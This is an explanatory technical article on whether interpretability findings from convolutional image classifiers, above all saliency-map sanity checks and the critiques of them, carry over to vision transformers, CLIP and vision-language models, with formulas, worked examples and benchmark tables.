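# How far conclusions from old vision models carry over to today's foundation models

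## Convolutional networks, transformers and what it means for a finding to carry over

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Through most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, and researchers studying how neural networks arrive at their outputs often used these. Between about 2013 and 2020 they reached several conclusions that people working on AI safety still cite. Some heat maps meant to explain a network's decision depended very little on the network. Networks seemed to classify objects by texture more than by shape. Adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier fail, seemed to exploit real patterns in the training data.

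Most large systems now use the transformer, a design that began in machine translation. Many are foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then put to many uses. A conclusion about a classifier from 2015 may hold for these models, hold only in part, or turn out to depend on the older design. To find out which, we need to know how the older and newer systems differ.

### From pixels to a class label

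A convolutional network (CNN) processes a picture with filters, which are small grids of numbers learned in training. The first layer slides each filter across the picture. At every position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the picture resembles the filter. One filter might detect vertical edges, another a change from green to blue. Each filter's sums form a new grid, called a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Pooling steps shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small square, so a filter deep in the network draws on a wide area of the original picture.

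The standard example is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It takes a picture 224 pixels on a side. The first layer has 64 filters, each seven pixels wide, and by the last layers the maps have shrunk to 7 by 7. The network averages each final map to a single number, and one more layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, one per class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. He and colleagues trained the network on 1.28 million hand-labelled photographs from ImageNet. Their own invention was the shortcut, which adds the result of each block of layers to the block's input, y = F(x) + x, instead of replacing the input. Shortcuts reduced the error of a 34-layer network on ImageNet from 28.5% to 25.0%. Transformers add to a running total in the same way, and language model researchers call that total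 the residual stream.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed the stack of filters. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which doesn't represent any part of the picture.

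Then comes attention. In each layer every vector produces a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. The layer compares each query with every key and turns the comparisons into weights:

A = softmax(qkᵀ / √d)

Here d is the length of a query, and the entry A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. Position i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and then passes each vector separately through a small network. After the last layer (the twelfth, in the base model), the classifier predicts the label from the class token alone, which by then contains information from the whole picture.

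Each filter in a CNN covers only a small neighbourhood, and because the same filter is applied across the whole image, it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern lies. Engineers build both properties into a CNN, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all of this from data. Even in a ViT's lowest layers, some heads attend to most of the image, while others stay local. Because less is built in, a ViT needs more training images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on 9 million images, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but it did better when they trained on 90 million or more.

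### Learning from captions and answering in words

Both of these classifiers choose from a fixed list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with ordinary text. Its model, CLIP, learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each text. Training compares every picture with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of all the others. To classify a picture, a user writes out the names of the candidate classes, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

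CLIP is a training method more than an architecture. Radford and colleagues trained five versions with a ResNet as the image encoder and three with a ViT, so a result about CLIP is not necessarily a result about transformers.

A vision-language model (VLM) goes further and writes its answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple example, LLaVA. A CLIP encoder turns the picture into patch vectors Z, and a learned matrix W converts them, H = WZ, into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these converted vectors with the user's question and produces an answer one token at a time. The first stage of training updated only W, using 595,000 captioned pictures. The second updated both W and the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. The encoder stayed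 fixed in both stages. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples from captions and object coordinates, without receiving the pictures.

The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular visual encoders. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) report in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* that most current VLMs go beyond LLaVA's scheme and train the encoder and language model together. Lee and colleagues instead froze an encoder of about 400 million parameters and a language model of 743 billion, GLM-5.2, and trained only a connector of 50 million. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about pictures, and still scored 42.3% with the pictures withheld, where random guessing would give 12.2%. Measuring what such a model takes from a picture therefore requires subtracting what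 it can answer from the text.

### What changed between the generations

A ResNet from 2015 and a VLM from 2026 differ in at least five ways that could change a finding: the architecture, the amount and kind of data, the training objective (predicting a label, matching an image to its caption, or predicting the next word), the training recipe, and the form of the output. These changed more or less together, so when a result about ResNets fails on a ViT, the cause may be one of the other differences rather than attention, the most obvious explanation.

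The training recipe, which includes the optimiser, the length of training and the random distortions applied to training pictures, is the easiest factor to overlook. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) used an up-to-date recipe to reach 80.4% on ImageNet with an unchanged ResNet-50 and no extra data. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu pointed out in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) that comparisons of ViTs with ResNets had often also compared a new recipe with an old one. They tried to separate the factors by comparing a ViT with ConvNeXt, a modernised CNN, once with ordinary labels and once with CLIP training. Within each kind of training, the two models had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 85.5% each with labels, and 67.0% (ViT) and 66.3% (ConvNeXt) with CLIP.

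The models still differed in behavior, including calibration, depending on both their architecture and their training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared older CNNs such as ResNet with other architectures and attributed the differences in calibration mainly to architecture. Vishniakov and colleagues found the modern CNN better calibrated than the ViT, the reverse of the earlier ranking, so the apparent weakness of convolution was a weakness of older CNNs. They also found both CLIP models overconfident, which suggests that training data and objective affect calibration too. Their comparison is limited, though, because it rests mainly on four ready-made models whose training data they could not control. Their result for CLIP also disagreed with the 2021 one, presumably because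 the two teams used different copies of CLIP.

When a model answers in words, it changes what a researcher can measure. A classifier gives every class a score for each picture, so an experimenter can alter the picture and measure how one score changes. A VLM gives a sentence, which depends on how the question is worded and on what the language model would have guessed without the picture. Lee and colleagues found that supplying the picture lowered GLM-5.2's accuracy by 14.1 points on a task that asks which of two surface points is lighter or darker. They attribute the drop to the model reasoning its way out of a text-based guess that was more accurate.

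### Three questions about one finding

"The finding carries over" can mean that the phenomenon recurs in the new model, that the test which first revealed it still works there, or that the explanation researchers gave for it still holds. It helps to ask about each separately.

Suppose a team in 2016 found that a CNN recognised boats by the water around them. When they painted the water grey, the score for "boat" collapsed. They blamed the filters, which they thought caught ripples more easily than the outline of a hull. Ten years later, a second team repeats the test on a VLM, which still identifies the boat, so the problem seems to have gone. But flat grey under a hull also looks like a harbour on a dull day. When the team pastes boats into car parks instead, the VLM labels them caravans. The team then adds photographs of boats on trailers to the training data, and both the VLM and the old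 CNN stop making the mistake. The reliance on background had therefore recurred in the VLM, but the old test missed it, and the original explanation was wrong even for the CNN. A developer who trusted that explanation would have redesigned the filters without fixing the problem.

The second question has to be answered first, because a test that no longer works can neither confirm the phenomenon nor rule it out. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they investigated whether the language model in their system builds concepts such as "dog" from raw visual features or receives them ready-made from the encoder and the connecting piece. A common tool, the logit lens, scores the model's internal state at a middle layer against the word vectors of the output layer, as if that middle layer were the last. On a photograph of a dog on grass, the patches covering the dog began to read as "dog"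 only in the middle layers. Neo and colleagues had reported the same for LLaVA, so an older observation had apparently recurred in a much larger model, which suggested that the language model builds the concepts itself.

Then they used a Jacobian lens, which corrects, to a first approximation, for what the remaining layers will do to the state. With this lens, the dog patches read as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier on the output of the connecting piece, before the language model had done anything, could already tell object from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All 78 layers together added at most 0.03. The dog example is a single photograph, but the classifier is separate evidence that the concepts come from the visual side. Only the method of reading the model had changed, so the earlier reading of LLaVA may need the same correction.

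When a finding concerns a model's internal parts, even "recurs" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which other models a finding covers. Trott treats a model as the product of its architecture, starting parameters and data, and distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism might be the same in two models: it might do the same job, sit in a similar place, appear at the same point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have the same geometry. Trott tested this by looking for attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment in small Pythia language models of four sizes, with nine random starting points for each size. The heads emerged around the thousandth training step in nearly all the models, but their place in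 the network varied a good deal more. These models shared their training data, and those of the same size differed only in their random start, so a CNN and a VLM differ far more than these models do from one another.

### Why safety arguments depend on the answer

People cite interpretability results as evidence about models built after the research was done. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out its internal computations. They say the vast majority of its work has covered three model families: CNN image models, text models based on BERT (a Google model from 2018), and text models based on GPT. They consider it an open question whether the methods transfer to other families, and a separate open question whether the conclusions do. Most of the evidence on heat maps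 also comes from CNNs, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues note in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026).

Even so, old conclusions are easily applied to new models. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues write in the present tense that "image models tend to rely more heavily on textural features" than people do, citing an experiment from 2019. This does little harm in a survey, but it would matter more in the uses they hope for, such as showing that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour, or helping developers carry out the risk evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires. They also reject as false the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 claim to a House of Lords committee that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem of AI models.

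Researchers can still reuse some of their work on one model when they study another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the internal states of 11 language models from five families. They fitted one map for each of the 110 ordered pairs by running both models on the same unlabelled prompts. They used the maps to transfer several tools, including a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that makes a model decline requests when an experimenter adds it. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while random directions reached at most 1%.

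That is strong evidence that simple directions correspond across language models. It does not cover circuits, the larger assemblies of parts that many mechanistic explanations describe, or transfer from image classifiers to other kinds of model. The transfer also depended on running the new model on the right kind of prompt. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map only on school mathematics problems, the transferred direction had 2% of the effect.

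## Heat maps and the randomization test of 2018

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's output. If a network labels a photograph "junco" (a small North American bird), the map might show the bird's head as bright and the branch as dark. By 2018 researchers had many ways of making such maps but nothing to check them against, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. They often judged the maps by how sensible they looked.

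Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed an easy test that replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the heat map changes. For some popular methods, the map hardly changed. They worked almost entirely with CNNs, and critics soon questioned whether the test was sound even for CNNs.

### Five attribution methods

A procedure that produces a heat map is an attribution method. The five that matter most here all start from the gradient. Write x for the picture, as a list of pixel values, and S(x) for the score of one class before the softmax. The gradient map is

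E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score rises as the pixel's value increases slightly. Gradient maps look speckled, and they can miss a feature the network relies on if the score has already levelled off. Gradient times input tries to correct for this by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

Integrated gradients use a baseline picture x̄, usually all black. The method averages the gradient over a series of pictures that run in a straight line from the baseline to x, and multiplies the average by the change in each pixel:

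E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

These values add up to S(x) − S(x̄), so the map divides the change in score among the pixels. A pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline gets zero, whatever the network.

Guided backpropagation alters the gradient on its way back through the network. CNNs usually pass each unit's sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary gradient signal passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive:

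R_l = R_(l+1) if f_l > 0 and R_(l+1) > 0, and otherwise R_l = 0

Here f_l is the unit's activity and R_(l+1) the signal arriving from the layer above. The resulting maps are crisp and easy to read.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over the Z positions of each map to get a weight, adds up the maps with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

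a_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij, and E(x) = ReLU(Σ_k a_k A^k)

The last feature maps are small, so the result is a coarse blob. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the blob by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate what a map should do using a model with only two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose training produced the weights (3, −1) and the input is (2, 4). The gradient is (3, −1), the same as the weights. Gradient times input gives (6, −4), which add up to the output, 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give (6, −4). The paper halves this figure for linear models, apparently because of an error in the integral, and the halved values would no longer add up to the output. If random weights, say (−0.2, 0.5), replace the trained ones, the gradient becomes (−0.2, 0.5) and gradient times input becomes (−0.4, 2). Both explanations change, as they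 should when the model changes. But if x₂ were 0, gradient times input would give it 0 whatever the weights, and a picture with a black background has hundreds of such inputs.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network and randomized its output layer, then the layer below, and so on until every layer was random. After each step they recomputed the heat map for the same picture and compared it with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained, to find out which layers a method depends on.

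The main network in the test was Inception v3, a Google CNN trained on ImageNet, which was randomized in 17 steps. The test also used a small CNN and a plain network without convolutions, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). It compared maps by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree in ranking pixels by importance. This was computed once with signed values and once with absolute values, which count evidence against a class as much as evidence for it. The ImageNet comparisons also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and HOG, a measure of local edge directions. Gradient maps compared with random noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

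The gradient map changed markedly as the weights became random, and Adebayo and colleagues report the same for Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same in every network, however many layers the researchers randomized. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave maps virtually indistinguishable from those for a network with completely random weights.

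With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the junco remained visible after many randomization steps. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, so mostly the same pixels still stood out. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which means that whether a pixel counted for or against "junco" had become random.

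Two of these verdicts are shakier than the others. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, so its pass depends on the measure. And guided Grad-CAM is a product in which one factor is Grad-CAM, so if Grad-CAM changes, the product ought to change too. One of the reviewers whose reports NIPS published on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. (NIPS is the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS.)

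The label test checks whether a map depends on what the network learned about the link between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures. It could do this only by memorizing them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. The gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit. In the integrated gradients maps, many values changed sign, but the digit was still clear, and an analyst could have mistaken the map for a legitimate one.

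If someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrains the network and gets the same heat map as before, then the map did not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. One NIPS reviewer was only partly convinced by this argument, because the features that help a network memorize a picture may also help classify it. In that case, some similarity between the two maps would be legitimate.

### Why outlines survive

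Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. The heat maps looked strikingly similar to this output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the image is labeled "bird" may well conclude that the network used the bird to classify it.

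To find out where the edges in the heat maps come from, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for those neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. The pattern of active positions, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, even if the filter is random. The NIPS reviewer who doubted the label test also objected to this analysis, arguing that such a network really is an edge detector followed by pooling, so a map of edges may be a correct explanation of it.

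There is a firmer, mathematical reason why guided backpropagation fails. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, considered a network with one layer of many random filters and random output weights. On any patch of the picture, the ReLU switches off the filters that point away from the patch, so those still active point towards it on average. The plain gradient adds the active filters with positive and negative weights, so the patch cancels out and noise remains. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights, so the filters add up to something close to the patch. Over the whole picture, the map is approximately the picture itself, whichever class the user asks about. For filters three pixels wide on a colour picture, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

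Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related defect in a wider family of methods, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the class score backwards through the network, in proportion to each unit's contribution. Some versions count only positive contributions, so each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form C = cγᵀ, which turns any vector into a multiple of c. The top layers can then change the map's strength but not its pattern. When Sixt and colleagues used one such version to explain "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph, the two maps were nearly identical. Other researchers had already used that version to look for evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Of the eight methods Sixt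 and colleagues analysed, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, still depended on the later layers.

### Signs, black pixels and text

Integrated gradients are a different case. In a workshop paper earlier that year, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and three of the same colleagues had claimed more broadly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent integrated gradients, defended the method in a note about that paper.

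Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black. With a black baseline, all of those pixels get a score of zero from any network. After absolute values are taken, the black pixels tie for last place in the maps of both the trained and the randomized network, and these ties alone raise the rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero. The correlation between the two networks' maps fell to 0 when they kept the signs, and to about 0.4 when they took absolute values but left out the black pixels. Multiplying the same picture by two unrelated random vectors also gives a correlation of roughly 0.4.

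The experiment's critics claimed only that it had failed to show integrated gradients were untrustworthy, not that the method was trustworthy. The fuller paper reached its mixed conclusion by reporting results with and without signs. Its warning against judging maps by their appearance still holds, because people look at the picture rather than the correlation, and a map drawn in absolute values hides the signs, which are what changed.

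Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the surviving outline comes from multiplying by the input. They computed integrated gradients on Inception with and without the factor (x − x̄). Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on, and SSIM was almost half that of the standard version. They also tested BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. In both versions, BERT's scores changed immediately, and the median similarity to the original was close to zero.

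They attribute the difference to how people build text explanations. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, and the researcher adds up the scores of the vector's entries to get one number per word. Positive and negative scores partly cancel, so little trace of the input remains. This is plausible, but the comparison changed the architecture, the kind of data and the similarity measure together, and its averages are based on ten examples. It shows that a verdict on integrated gradients for photographs doesn't automatically hold for text, but it doesn't show whether the transformer architecture contributed to the difference. Researchers have since run the test on far larger language models.

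### The choice of task

An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network that preserves the content of the picture will also yield a map of the digit. The two maps can therefore match even if the heat-map method depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection to the randomization test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspected that ImageNet's single centred objects had a similar effect.

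They designed tasks in which the answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name what had been added and a second to name the digit. For the last, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the item that was on a list including espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both photographs when applied to a random one. The plain gradient behaved in the same way, so guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, did as well on these tasks as the plain gradient, which had passed it.

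This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nie and colleagues, which is about random networks. Training may leave the lower layers with filters that respond weakly to baboons, and a method that redraws whatever gets through those layers would then leave the baboon out. But the evidence is weak, because Yona and Greenfeld present only a few maps and judge them by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. They do establish that a match between two maps on one task can come from the task. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

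### Noise gets the best score

The most thorough criticism of the randomization test came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, one of the methods the test had cast doubt on. They first showed that its results contradict those of occlusion tests, in which the experimenter covers the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. The fall should be steep if those are the regions the network uses. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions one after another in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, for three CNNs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse than them on the randomization test.

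Part of the reason lies in SSIM. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The test rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomization. If the two maps have nothing to do with each other, σ_AB is zero and the second factor almost vanishes. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 give a second factor of about 0.50, whereas two patches of unrelated noise give 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots each time would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they get some of this benefit without being any more faithful to the model. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for squared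 differences, so another standard measure doesn't solve the problem.

Binder and colleagues also argued that a good map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, trained or random, and a faithful map will leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong activity also tends to stay influential when it passes through a random layer. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into the layer, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%. In a ResNet, the shortcuts also carry activity around the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still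 clearly correlated with the old ones. The model had barely changed, so there was little reason to expect its explanation to change.

This only partly rehabilitates guided backpropagation. The argument about upper layers applies only while some trained layers remain, so it doesn't cover the bone X-rays, where every weight was random, or the proof that guided backpropagation approximately redraws its input in a random network. The method may also have succeeded under occlusion because it marks strong outlines. In photographs with one prominent object, those outlines often belong to the object, and blurring the object lowers the score. Binder and colleagues didn't include an edge detector in the comparison, which would have shown how much this matters. They do concede that occlusion has faults, since the blurred pictures are partly implausible and different ways of covering a region give different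 results.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, that changing a model's weights changes its behaviour and should change its explanation. But they would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had any effect. A clear lack of effect can rule a method out for some purposes. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help an engineer find a fault that the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues limited their conclusion in the same way, and allowed that such a map might still be informative about the architecture.

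Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because random dots would pass too. One of the NIPS reviewers pointed out in 2018 that the test could identify bad explanation methods but couldn't really identify good ones, and recent users mostly treat it that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two checks necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies the weight test to Aurora, a foundation model for weather forecasting. The heat maps faded as more of the network became random and collapsed once the randomization reached the input layers, so they depend on what Aurora learned. *GeoXplain* adds that this alone does not show that they are scientifically valid.

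Even the yes-or-no answer depends on how much change is enough, and the amount can vary with the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, an older CNN, and compared the maps from a new variant of LRP before and after. Rank correlation was about 1.00 and HOG similarity about 0.99, which would mean the maps had barely changed, but SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56, which would mean they had changed a good deal. Another evaluation, *Playing the network backward* (2026), deliberately leaves out SSIM and cites Binder and colleagues as the reason.

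Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before the comparison, which removes much of the noise. Gradient methods then scored worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. Yet the largest gap between methods on ResNet-18 shrank only from about 0.50 to 0.46, so noise can't fully explain the original ranking. The second version replaces the similarity measures with entropy, a measure of how widely a map's values are spread, and scores each method by how much the entropy rises when the whole network is randomized. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods on this score.

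Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, and the heat maps from all ten changed at least a little under randomization, so every method passes if any change counts as passing. No method ranked first across all four combinations of network and dataset. As a control, they included a map of random numbers, which should have ranked last every time. In some settings, it scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM.

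## Whether heat-map results from convolutional networks hold for transformers

Nearly all the heat-map methods from the CNN era work on a ViT with a few code changes, and the maps look much like the older ones. But some of these methods rely on assumptions about a network's internals that hold for a ResNet but not for a ViT.

### What changes inside the network

Grad-CAM fits a ResNet unusually well. The network's last step averages each feature map, and the class score is a weighted sum of those averages, plus a constant:

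S = Σ_k w_k (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

The gradient is therefore w_k/Z at every position of map k, so Grad-CAM's weights are the classifier's weights divided by a constant. Summing the maps with these weights gives each position's exact contribution to the score.

In a ViT, the score comes from the class token, which collects information from the patches through a softmax, so each patch's weight depends on all the others. The patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradient is zero. To use Grad-CAM, a programmer has to take the vectors that enter the last layer, drop the class token and arrange the rest in a grid.

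Positions in that grid also correspond less reliably to places in the picture than they do in a convolutional network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) explains that attention spreads information between patches in every layer, and that the small network after each attention step then mixes it nonlinearly. By the last layer, the vector at the position of a dog's ear may contain a good deal of information about grass elsewhere in the picture.

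Gradient maps need fewer assumptions, because the score still has a gradient for every pixel. Guided backpropagation, the method that failed most clearly in 2018, is harder to transfer. Its rule applies to ReLUs, but ViTs normally use a smooth function called GELU, so the method has no exact counterpart in a standard ViT.

### Attention rollout

Transformers also offer something that a ResNet lacks, the attention weights themselves. The simplest map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer. This ignores all the mixing in earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for language models in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the original patches. Let A_l be the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over the heads, and let I be the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut that carries each vector past the attention step unchanged.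 Then

R_0 = I, and R_l = ½(A_l + I) R_(l−1)

The heat map is the class token's row of the final R.

Suppose a model has two layers and its input has two patches, an ear and some grass. In the first layer, the grass vector attends only to the ear, while the other vectors attend to themselves. In the second, the class token attends only to the grass. The last layer's attention map would put all its weight on the grass. In the rollout, the class token's row is 0.5 for the token itself, 0.25 for the ear and 0.25 for the grass, because after the first layer, half of the grass vector's content comes from the ear.

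Rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLP blocks between attention layers. It also doesn't depend on the class, so for a photograph of an espresso and a baboon, it produces the same map for both. Later methods reintroduce gradients to try to fix this. Transformer-MM, for example, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class, keeps the positive part and combines the results across layers.

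### Thirteen methods on eight models

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, applying 13 attribution methods to eight trained classifiers. Six of the methods were based on gradients, two were Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, two were based on attention, and three covered or replaced parts of the image. The classifiers were one CNN (ResNet-50), the standard ViT-B/16, and six later designs. These included Swin-B, which restricts attention to small windows, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a formula that omits the softmax and takes less computation. The two attention-based methods, rollout and a version of LRP adapted to attention, ran only on ViT-B/16, because the other models lack a class token or use kinds of attention for which the LRP version has no rules.

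The 1,000 test pictures came from ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to ImageNet photographs. Every map explained the class the model had predicted. The researchers took absolute values of all maps before scoring them, so the study can't show whether a method gets the signs right.

One of the benchmark's two measures of localization was the pointing game, an older score that counts a hit when a map's brightest pixel falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by this score on each model and correlated the rankings for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean perfect transfer and 0 is chance. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was 0.17.

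The first number for each combination in the table is the pointing score, which Nishankar and colleagues kept only for comparison with earlier work. The second is their preferred measure of localization, the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's true outline. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over those copies.

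| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
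| Random | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

The first numbers are so high because the rectangles are large. They cover 59% of the picture on average, and a point chosen at random lands inside one 61% of the time. Grad-CAM's maps for Swin-B start as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, and a coarse blob near the middle of the picture will almost always peak inside the rectangle. Grad-CAM therefore scored 1.00 on Swin-B even though only about half of its map was on the object. On the stricter measure, no method scored above 0.60 on any model, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

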